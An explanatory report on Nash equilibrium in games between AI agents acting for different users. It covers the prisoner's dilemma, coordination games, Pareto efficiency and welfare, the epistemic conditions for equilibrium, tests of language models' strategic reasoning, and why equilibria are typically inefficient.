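# Nash equilibrium between AI agents acting for users: when it applies, and why a stable outcome can be a bad one

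## Simultaneous games, equilibrium and two tests of a good outcome

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists use it as the standard prediction when several decision-makers choose without seeing one another's choices and each one's result depends on what everyone does. John Nash published the idea in 1950, and economists have since applied it to auctions, price competition and arms races. It also applies to AI agents, programs that now book, buy, bid and negotiate for people and firms, because an agent working for one user (the person or firm it acts for, which economists call the "principal") often meets an agent working for another. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call such situations delegation games and give the examples of virtual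 assistants trying to schedule a meeting and self-driving cars on the same roads.

An outcome's stability is separate from whether it is good for the users. The smallest example that shows the difference has two players with two actions each.

### Two agents and a payoff table

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small shop, and each has an AI agent that handles purchasing. Each agent has a list of reliable suppliers and must decide whether to send it to the other shop. Each decides once, before learning what the other did. Sending the list lowers the payoff of the sender's user by 1, because a rival now has it, and raises the receiving user's payoff by 2. A shop that neither sends nor receives a list gets a payoff of 1. The table below calls sending the list "cooperate" and keeping it "defect", and gives Ana's payoff first in each cell.

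| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ana's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) uses the same payoffs for two suspects who can each stay quiet or inform on the other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave them to current language models, and a later section covers the results. The game is about as old as Nash's definition. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) traces it to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and made up the story of the two prisoners for a talk to psychologists.

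A simultaneous game consists of players, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Here the players are the agents and the payoffs are their users', assuming that each agent's preferences match its user's (discussed in the next section). The game is also one-shot, with no history and no later rounds. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. The simplest kind picks one action with certainty. A mixed strategy picks among the actions at random with fixed probabilities, and each player then cares about its expected payoff, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

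In Ana and Ben's game, if Ana's agent cooperates with probability p and Ben's with probability q, Ana's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q and Ben's is 1 − q + 2p. With p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, Ana's expected payoff is 1 and Ben's is 1.75.

### Finding the equilibrium

The rest of this report relies mainly on three definitions. In the notation used here, uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ is that player's strategy, and s₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone else. The letter t is an alternative strategy, and a and b are single actions.

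| Term | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | A choice that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do | uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every tᵢ |
| Dominant action | An action that is best for a player whatever the others do | uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every bᵢ and every a₋ᵢ |
| Nash equilibrium | A combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others | uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every tᵢ |

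The first and third lines of notation look nearly alike, but a best response concerns one player and takes the others' behaviour as fixed, while an equilibrium requires the same inequality to hold for all players at once.

One can find the equilibrium of a small game by checking, for each cell, whether any player could do better by switching alone. If both agents cooperate, Ana gets 2, but her agent could have got her 3 by defecting, so this cell is not an equilibrium. If Ana's agent cooperates and Ben's defects, Ana gets 0, but her agent could have got her 1 by defecting too. The same reasoning rules out the cell where Ben's agent cooperates and Ana's defects. If both defect, each user gets 1, and an agent that switched alone would reduce its user's payoff to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

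The formula for expected payoffs is quicker and also covers mixed strategies. Ana's payoff, 1 − p + 2q, falls as p rises, whatever q is, so her agent does best with p = 0. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives Ana a higher payoff than cooperation whatever Ben's agent does. The same holds for Ben's agent. The formula also shows the source of the problem. The large term in Ana's payoff is 2q, and only Ben's agent controls q. Ana's agent controls p, which lowers Ana's payoff by p and raises Ben's by 2p, but a purely self-interested agent ignores the benefit to Ben.

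Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008), in *Games in Normal Form*, set the same problem in computer networking. Two people share a network, and each can run software that slows down when the line is congested or software that does not. If both slow down, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If neither does, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one slows down, that user has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has none. The exact numbers matter little, because any table is a prisoner's dilemma if each player's payoff is highest from defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

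Holt and Roth offer a simple general test for equilibrium, which is whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time. Mutual cooperation fails the test because both agents would want to reconsider. Mutual defection passes because neither would, even though both users might wish the pair had announced something else.

### What Nash proved and what he left open

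Some games have no equilibrium in which every player picks a single action. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails; one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by switching. The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. An inspector has a similar reason to audit at random, since the other side could work around a predictable schedule.

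Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that "counter" it. One combination counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. The set of countering combinations is convex, because a blend of two best responses is also a best response, and the mapping has a closed graph, which is a form of continuity. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some combination counters itself. In that combination every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so it is an equilibrium.

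The theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists, and a game can have several. In a version of an example from Osborne, two agents must each pick an old or a new video service for a call between their users. If both pick the old service, each user gets 1. If both pick the new one, each gets 2. If they differ, the call fails and both get 0. Both matching choices are equilibria, even though the old service is worse for both users, because an agent that switches to the new service alone loses the call. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks the old service with probability 2/3. The call then fails four times in nine, and each user's expected payoff is 2/3, which is less than either matching choice gives. Nash noted that different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, except in two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Garrido-Merchán (2026),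 in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes from a similar game that a report that an algorithm "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

The theorem also doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium. Osborne's justification is that members of large populations play the game repeatedly with changing partners until behaviour settles, and by then each knows what to expect from the others. Two agents that meet once have no such experience. Holt and Roth list other readings. An equilibrium is the only advice one could give to all the players at once without some player having reason to ignore it, and it is the only kind of agreement that holds without outside enforcement. Garrido-Merchán prefers to call it a consistency condition, and cites results that rule out any general guarantee that agents learning separately will reach one. This gap matters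 a great deal in the video-call game but hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent has a dominant action and doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

### Pareto efficiency and social welfare

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection fails this test, because mutual cooperation gives both users 2 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation passes, because the only outcome Ana would prefer leaves Ben with 0, and the only one Ben would prefer leaves Ana with 0. The two outcomes where one user gets 3 and the other gets 0 also pass, because any other outcome would give the user with 3 less. So mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

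Pareto efficiency is a weak test. It counts 3, 0 as efficient and does not rank it against 2, 2. In a zero-sum game it rules out no outcome, since any change in the payoffs hurts somebody. Its advantage is that it doesn't require comparing one player's payoff with another's. Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask the reader to imagine receiving each player's payoff in a different currency, with all the exchange rates unknown. Pareto comparisons are the ones that hold at every exchange rate. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three at any rate, but ranking ten and three against nine and four requires knowing the rate.

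Social welfare, the sum of payoffs over a stated group, ranks every outcome. For Ana and Ben together, mutual cooperation totals 4, each outcome where only one defects totals 3, and mutual defection totals 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the social optimum, the feasible outcome with the highest social welfare. The price of anarchy is the optimum's welfare divided by that of the worst equilibrium, here 4/2 = 2. Sourbut and colleagues use the average instead of the sum, which gives the same ranking as long as the group stays the same.

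Adding payoffs requires a common scale, however, and the theory of choice does not supply one. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they represent. To show this, Leyton-Brown and Shoham multiply one player's payoffs by 1,000. Doing the same to Ana's payoffs gives the following.

| Outcome (Ana's agent, Ben's agent) | Original payoffs | Sum | Payoffs with Ana's × 1,000 | Sum |
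|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 2,000, 2 | 2,002 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 3 | 3,000, 0 | 3,000 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1,000, 1 | 1,001 |

Ana's preferences haven't changed, so defection is still dominant, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and the same three cells are still Pareto efficient. But the social optimum has moved to the cell where Ana defects and Ben cooperates. Any factor above 2 would move it there, not just 1,000.

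Anyone who reports a welfare total has therefore chosen a scale, even if they don't say so. Money is a natural scale if an extra dollar means about the same to each user, and minutes of delay can work for road traffic. Sourbut and colleagues instead normalise each player's payoffs by shifting them by a constant and dividing by a measure of the payoffs' size. They acknowledge that many normalisations are possible, and a different one can change which outcome has the highest total.

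Which group is counted matters as much as the scale. Osborne mentions that two firms setting prices can face a prisoner's dilemma. "Cooperation" there means that both keep prices high, which is the optimum if only the firms are counted, but probably not if their customers are counted too.

### What "simultaneous" means for software

Two programs rarely act at the same instant, but they can still play a simultaneous game. *A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) explains simultaneity in terms of information, meaning that each player chooses a plan without knowing what plan any other player has chosen. If Ana's agent decides at nine and Ben's at noon, the game is still simultaneous as long as Ben's agent does not learn Ana's choice before committing and Ana's agent cannot revise it in the meantime.

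Researchers who run games between language models make the choices simultaneous by controlling what each model reads. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, keep each agent in a separate session. A central program asks the agents for their actions one by one and works out the results only when it has them all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a six-seat game in which each model gets its own call, and all the calls in a round contain the same history. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, make messages simultaneous too. Two agents each write a non-binding message before they act, and the program holds back the first message until the second is written, then shows both before either agent picks an action. All three set-ups run for several rounds, so the choices are simultaneous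 within a round but the games are not one-shot.

Outside an experiment, the agents' choices may not be hidden from each other. A booking page that shows the remaining slots, or a log that both agents can read, may reveal the earlier choice to the later agent, which makes the game sequential. The effect depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested second mover defects whatever it sees, the first mover can work this out, and both still defect. In matching pennies, the second mover can then always win. In the video-call game, seeing the earlier choice helps both users. Ana's agent picks the new service, Ben's agent sees this and follows, and each user gets 2.

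## What must hold for agents to play a Nash equilibrium

In the video-call game, suppose Ana's agent expects Ben's agent to pick the old service, while Ben's agent expects Ana's to pick the new one. Ana's agent then picks the old service, Ben's picks the new one, and the call fails. Both agents were rational in the game-theoretic sense, because each chose the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. But the outcome is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have made the call work by switching. To reach an equilibrium, the agents also needed to predict each other's choices correctly.

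Agents can form accurate beliefs about each other's play by reasoning about what the others know and expect, by learning from earlier rounds, or by computing an equilibrium and playing their parts in it. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can play its equilibrium strategy without accurate beliefs. Language models are much better at some of these methods than at others.

The relevant payoffs are the ones the agents maximise. Agents whose goals differ from their users' can still reach an equilibrium, but of a different game from the one their users' goals define. The section on two cars covers this problem.

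### Two agents that reason about each other

Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) first shows that players' choices form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. This follows directly from the definition, but agents that choose simultaneously seldom know each other's choices.

In a two-player game, knowing what the other player believes can replace knowing what it will choose. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, "knows" means "assigns probability 1 to".

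The proof starts from what Ben's agent knows about Ana's: that it is rational, what its payoffs are, and what its conjecture is. Any action that Ben's agent thinks Ana's might choose must therefore be a best response to that conjecture. The same argument applies with the agents swapped, so each conjecture gives weight only to best responses to the other, as an equilibrium requires. The failed call breaks the condition on conjectures. If Ben's agent had known that Ana's expected the old service, it would not have expected Ana's to pick the new one.

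The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in the agents' beliefs, but their actions may still not match. Suppose each agent expects the other to pick the old service with probability 2/3, as in the game's mixed equilibrium. Both services then have the same expected payoff, so either choice is rational. Ana's agent may pick the old one and Ben's the new one, and the call then fails even though all the theorem's conditions hold.

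One agent can sometimes know what another believes, though this may seem an odd thing to assume. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, a car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what they show, so she knows what he expects of her. Two purchasing agents that draw on the same published record of past deals could be in a similar position. Running the same model might also let agents know each other's beliefs. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each of thirteen language models that its counterparts were running the same model. But equilibrium assumes that agents choose independently, and copies of one model may not. The section on the prisoner's dilemma covers this problem.

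### Three or more agents

With a third player, the conditions become much stronger. Everyone must still know the payoffs and that all the players are rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players also need a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Under these conditions, all the players agree on what to expect from each of the others, and these shared expectations form an equilibrium.

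Part of the reason is that two players may disagree about what a third will do. But Aumann and Brandenburger show that players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when they agree. In one example, two players play matching pennies and a third can bet on the result. The bet pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, while staying out pays 2. In equilibrium the coins are independent and match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player stays out. If the third player instead thinks that the coins match three times in four, though each is still equally likely to show heads or tails, the bet is worth 2.25 and the third player takes it. Everyone is rational and agrees on the odds for each coin separately, but this is not an equilibrium.

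Nash equilibrium rules out the third player's belief that the other two choices were connected. But that belief is quite reasonable when the others are AI agents that may share a model or a data source. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the language models that advise players as players themselves. It proves that if each model advises players in only one role, the one-shot equilibria among the models produce exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the original game. The result does not cover a model that advises both buyers and sellers.

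These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can "blunder into" an equilibrium. When a condition fails, the analyst loses a reason to predict equilibrium, but the agents may still play one.

### What rationality alone predicts

If payoffs and rationality are common knowledge but nobody knows what the others expect, the appropriate concept is rationalizability. Dekel and Gul review this result, which Bernheim and Pearce published separately in 1984, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. The procedure deletes every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeats this in the smaller game until no more can be deleted. Players may choose any strategy that remains.

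How much this predicts depends on the game. In Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, one round of deletion leaves only defection. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a game that takes one more round. A seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

| | Buyer buys | Buyer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Seller offers high quality | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
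| Seller offers low quality | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller does better with low quality whether or not the buyer buys. The buyer has no dominant action, but once it rules out high quality, it does best not to buy. To rule out high quality, the buyer's agent has to know the seller's payoffs and expect the seller's agent to act on them. In the video-call game, deleting dominated actions removes nothing, because each service is an agent's best choice if the other agent chooses it too. Rationalizability therefore allows the agents to choose different services, in which case the call fails.

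An agent cannot always avoid all this by assuming that a competent opponent will predict it correctly. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, gives the example of two players who want to meet but prefer different places. If each is sure that the other will foresee its choice and go along, each heads for its own favourite place and they miss each other. Ismail proves that knowing that everyone is rational can contradict knowing that everyone's beliefs will be correct, though not in two-player zero-sum games.

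Dekel and Gul are dissatisfied with attempts to derive Nash equilibrium from what players know, partly because they doubt the common prior, which is the assumption that players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Their doubt matters for AI agents from different developers, because there is no reason to assume that models trained on different data satisfy this assumption.

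### How deeply language models reason

In some games, players need many steps of reasoning to reach the equilibrium. In one guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The target cannot exceed 66.7. If everyone sees this and guesses no higher, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 0, which is the equilibrium. People stop reasoning well before that point, and first guesses in the original experiment averaged about 37.

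Level-k theory describes such players by the number of steps they take. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and so on. If level 0 guesses 50, then level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. Each player believes the others stop one step before it does. These beliefs cannot all be right, so play generally does not reach equilibrium.

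Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found this pattern in Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every setting of sampling randomness. Teo also ran a ten-round game in which four players could contribute tokens to a common pot that returned 0.4 of each token to every player. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Even when the instructions identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount in nearly every setting. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning associated with a type of game instead of working it out from the specific game they are playing.

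This is good evidence against assuming that small, older models play an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence about current models. Teo cites other work in which more capable models do defect in the last round and guess around 18 in the guessing game.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in games where each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets 24 extra for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

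When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the four models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54%, mainly because it often stopped one step short. Every model came within one level at least 80% of the time. The errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from getting a best response wrong.

The results changed when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past actions. Even with the least noisy histories, accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% in the request game but fell to 10% to 18% in an auction where every bidder pays and to below 3% in a bargaining game. These models can usually work out a best response to a belief they are given, but equilibrium also requires them to form that belief from evidence, which they do much less reliably.

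### Learning from earlier rounds

Agents that meet repeatedly need not know each other's beliefs at the start, because they can watch each other play and adjust. Kang traces the theory to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who showed in 1993 that rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule can learn to predict one another, and that their play then approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. The main condition is that beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player assigns probability zero to anything that actual play could produce.

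John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that this condition is harder to meet than it looks. Each player must be able to learn the strategy the other is actually using, and that strategy must be optimal after every possible history, including histories that never occur. In many cases, no strategy is both learnable and optimal. In 2022, Thomas Norman weakened the condition so that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes.

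Norman's repair does not cover a class he calls MM\* games. In these games, the best payoff each player can get by committing to one action is below the payoff its opponents can hold it down to. Matching pennies is an example. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player who randomises equally gets 1/2 on average, while a player who commits to heads gets 0 once the opponent responds. Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma is not in the class, because an agent that commits to defection gets at least 1, and the other agent cannot hold it below 1.

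The theory also assumes that players always choose the best action given their beliefs, but a language model samples its output. Kang therefore models an agent that draws one guess about the opponent's strategy from its beliefs and best-responds to that guess. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, sampling this way lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two guesses drawn independently from its beliefs would differ. An agent that gives one strategy 90% and another 10% loses at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.02. The limit shrinks as the agent learns and becomes more certain of the opponent's strategy.

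Kang proves that such agents, with probability 1, eventually play in a way that stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, and as close as one likes. The assumptions are substantial:

- The game repeats without end, every agent sees all past actions, and the game is not MM\*.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies that the others might be using, and the true one is on the list.
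- Experience eventually singles out the true strategy, or others that call for the same response.
- The agent carries out the plan it has selected.

Kang also extends the theorem to agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations. Neither version gives an upper bound on how long convergence takes or specifies which equilibrium the agents will reach. "Zero-shot" in Kang's title means the agents need no extra training. The theorem does not apply to a game played once.

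An agent that predicts only the others' next action and best-responds to it can converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Cooperation that depends on later punishment requires the agent to compare plans for the whole future.

Kang tested this by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma and the seller's game above. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, and Kang ran each game 20 times for each procedure. The table gives the share of play in rounds 190 to 200 that matched an equilibrium action or a cooperative pattern named in the prompt.

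| Procedure | Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | Named cooperative pattern, payoffs known | Named cooperative pattern, payoffs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, reasoning switched off | 100% in four games, 0% in the seller's game | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next action, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guess the opponent's strategy, then compare long-run plans | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

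The contrast in the middle column fits the theory well. The first column is weaker evidence, because in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as success. The long-run planner also had a lot of help. Its prompt included the name of the cooperative pattern and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it, and the planner chose its guess about the opponent's strategy from a supplied list. It then simulated candidate strategies to find the best reply. Two copies running the same procedure are also likely to satisfy the assumption that the opponent's true strategy is on the list. Agents from different developers, without such a list, would have to infer each other's strategies from past play, which Zhang and Sarkar found unreliable.

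### Computing an equilibrium

Agents could also try to calculate an equilibrium directly, but this may be infeasible for large games. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) cites a 2009 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, as Nash's theorem guarantees here, but finding it may mean following an enormously long chain of steps. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. This also weakens the prediction that agents will play an equilibrium, because they are unlikely to settle reliably on one that no computer could find in a reasonable time.

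But this kind of hardness concerns the worst cases as games grow, and matters little for small games. Sinishaw and colleagues worked with two-player games of up to ten actions per player. They found the pure equilibria by checking every cell of the payoff table, at most 100, and the mixed equilibria with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games.

Having many agents doesn't necessarily make a game hard either. Fifty agents with two actions each have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. But if the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, which leaves 51 possibilities. Sinishaw and colleagues use the same shortcut for their team games. Open-ended actions are a more serious obstacle. *LLM Active Alignment* points out that a language model's strategy maps prompts and histories to text, and nobody can list all the possibilities.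 An agent negotiating a contract in free text may therefore face a much larger game than one choosing between two roads.

Even a perfect calculation would not tell the agents which of the video-call game's three equilibria to play.

### Zero-sum games

Beliefs matter much less when two players have exactly opposed interests. In matching pennies, with the loser paying the winner 1, a player who shows heads and tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. More generally, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent believes or does. In equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so switching strategies cannot raise the opponent's payoff and, because the game is zero-sum, cannot lower the first player's.

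The video-call game offers no such protection, even to an agent that plays its part in the better equilibrium.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' play with exact equilibria in computer-generated two-player card games. The games are zero-sum, with hidden hands and several stages of betting. Players mostly act in turn, so these are not one-shot simultaneous games in the everyday sense, but the guarantee still applies because a strategy can be a complete plan for playing a deal. The models kept no memory between deals, so learning about the opponent played little part.

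Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play 1,080 matches against those strategies. The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no expected loss in 99.1% of its decisions. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how far the models' play is from equilibrium in those games.

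A player can break even against an equilibrium player without playing the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who flips a fair coin, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models typically do not randomise as equilibrium requires, and that the strongest model almost always repeats its choice in the same situation. By their estimate, an opponent who exploited the top models' habits in these games would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal, assuming that the models' other moves followed the equilibrium. A player with such habits would lose heavily in matching pennies.

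An equilibrium strategy may also miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. In a three-card game, Astra calculated that a player with the lowest card should bluff with probability 9/13. It then played against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every bluff, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed and would have done better never to bluff.

### Which concept to use when a condition fails

If the agents know each other's payoffs and trust each other's rationality but have no reason to share expectations, rationalizability is the safer prediction. It may allow several outcomes, as in the video-call game, so the analyst also needs evidence about how the particular agents behave. If the agents stop reasoning after a few steps, a level-k model may predict better.

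If the agents' choices depend on a shared signal, the right concept is correlated equilibrium, in which the signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Sinishaw and colleagues give a game in which both players want to match but prefer different actions. The players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and, in the version worked here, nothing if they differ. When they randomise independently in equilibrium, each averages 1.2. If they instead both choose A or both choose B according to a public coin toss, each averages 2.5, and neither gains by disobeying, since the other will follow the coin. For software, the signal could be a timestamp or a platform notice that both agents read.

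Correlated equilibrium can arise without anyone setting up a signal. Ismail cites Robert Aumann's 1987 result that common knowledge of rationality and a common prior lead to correlated equilibrium, even if the players do not know one another's conjectures. Correlated equilibrium is therefore a natural prediction for agents that draw on related information without announcing what they expect.

If the agents expect to meet again, the relevant equilibria are those of the repeated game. These can include cooperation that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. A later section considers repetition as a remedy for bad equilibria.

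### A checklist for the cases

| Question about the case | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| Does each agent maximise its user's payoff? | If not, find the equilibrium using the agents' payoffs, then judge the outcome by the users'. |
| Do the agents choose without seeing one another's choices? | If not, analyse the game as a sequence of moves. |
| Are their choices independent? | If they share a signal, use correlated equilibrium. If they are copies of one model, the usual argument for equilibrium needs re-examining. |
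| Does every agent have a strictly dominant action? | If so, rational agents will take it, whatever they believe about the others. |
| If not, do they know one another's payoffs and trust one another's rationality? | If so, keep deleting dominated strategies. If not, delete only those that are dominated at the start. |
| Does more than one outcome survive? | If so, look for a reason why the agents' expectations would agree. With three or more agents, shared expectations about each one separately may not be enough. |
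| Have the agents learned from earlier rounds? | If so, check whether they could identify the others' strategies and whether they plan beyond the next round. |
| Will they meet again? | If so, consider equilibria of the repeated game. |
| Is the game small, or are the agents interchangeable? | If so, computing an equilibrium is probably not the obstacle. |
| Is it a two-player zero-sum game? | If so, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, provided the agent can randomise where the strategy requires it. |

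## Why a stable outcome can be worse for everyone

Ana's and Ben's agents can meet every condition in the previous section and still leave each user with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 2. This can happen because an equilibrium only requires that neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation requires both agents to change, so mutual defection can be an equilibrium even though both users would be better off with cooperation.

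### The effect that each agent ignores

An externality is an effect of one player's choice on another's payoff that the chooser does not count. In Ana's payoff from the prisoner's dilemma, 1 − p + 2q, the externality is 2q, which depends only on how likely Ben's agent is to cooperate. Without this term and the matching 2p in Ben's payoff, the payoffs would be 1 − p and 1 − q. Both agents would still defect and each user would still get 1, but 1 would be the most anyone could get, so the outcome would be Pareto efficient. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) covers this way of splitting payoffs for games in general. The part of a player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions has no effect on the equilibria, but it affects which outcomes are Pareto efficient.

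The same thing happens when agents choose amounts. Suppose both agents search one supplier's website for bargains. Ana's agent chooses to run x searches per minute, and Ben's chooses y. Extra searches find better prices, with diminishing returns, but slow the site down for the other agent. Let Ana's payoff be 10x − x² − 4y and Ben's be 10y − y² − 4x.

Ana's agent controls only the 10x − x² part of her payoff, which peaks at x = 5. Ben's agent also does best with 5, so in equilibrium each user gets 50 − 25 − 20 = 5. If both agents cut back to 4.9, each user loses only 0.01 from their own agent's cut, because the curve is nearly flat at its peak, and gains 0.4 from the other agent's cut, for a net gain of 0.39. Further joint cuts keep helping until each agent runs 3 searches and each user gets 9. But an agent that cut back to 4.9 alone would leave its own user 0.01 worse off.

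The general argument for two players uses the same two facts. Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be smooth payoffs, and take an interior equilibrium, meaning one where neither player is at the end of its range. Each player's own derivative must then be zero, ∂u₁/∂x = 0 and ∂u₂/∂y = 0, or a small change would pay. If the players change their actions by small amounts dx and dy, the payoffs change by approximately

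du₁ ≈ (∂u₁/∂y) dy  and  du₂ ≈ (∂u₂/∂x) dx.

Each player's gain depends on the other's change. If both of these effects are nonzero, both players gain when dy has the sign that raises u₁ and dx has the sign that raises u₂. Each player also loses by leaving their own best response, but this loss is proportional to the square of the change, so the gain outweighs it when the changes are small enough.

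### How typical inefficiency is

*Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1986) proves that Nash equilibria are usually inefficient in games with any number of players and twice continuously differentiable payoffs. In a "generic" game of this kind, the number of equilibria is finite, and an equilibrium can be Pareto efficient only if at least one player is at a corner of its strategy set. If an agent picks a number from 0 to 1, its corners are 0 and 1. If it picks from a list of actions, possibly at random, its corners are the pure strategies, in which it picks one action with certainty. A generic game stays generic under any small enough change in payoffs, and an arbitrarily small change can make any other game of this kind generic.

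In an example from Dubey's 1983 working paper, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Each has a favourite pair of numbers and loses the squared distance between that pair and the actual one. Suppose the numbers are the length and cost of an event that Ana and Ben are planning. Ana's agent sets the length, and Ben's sets the cost. Ana wants 0.2 for both, and Ben wants 0.8. In equilibrium, the event is short (0.2) and expensive (0.8), and each user loses 0.36. If both numbers were 0.5, each user would lose only 0.18.

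If Ana and Ben wanted exactly the same length, the equilibrium would be efficient, but even a slight disagreement would make it inefficient. Efficiency is more robust when both want the event to be shorter than the minimum length on offer. Ana's agent then picks the minimum and Ben's agent picks Ben's favourite cost. This outcome is efficient, and remains so if their tastes shift a little.

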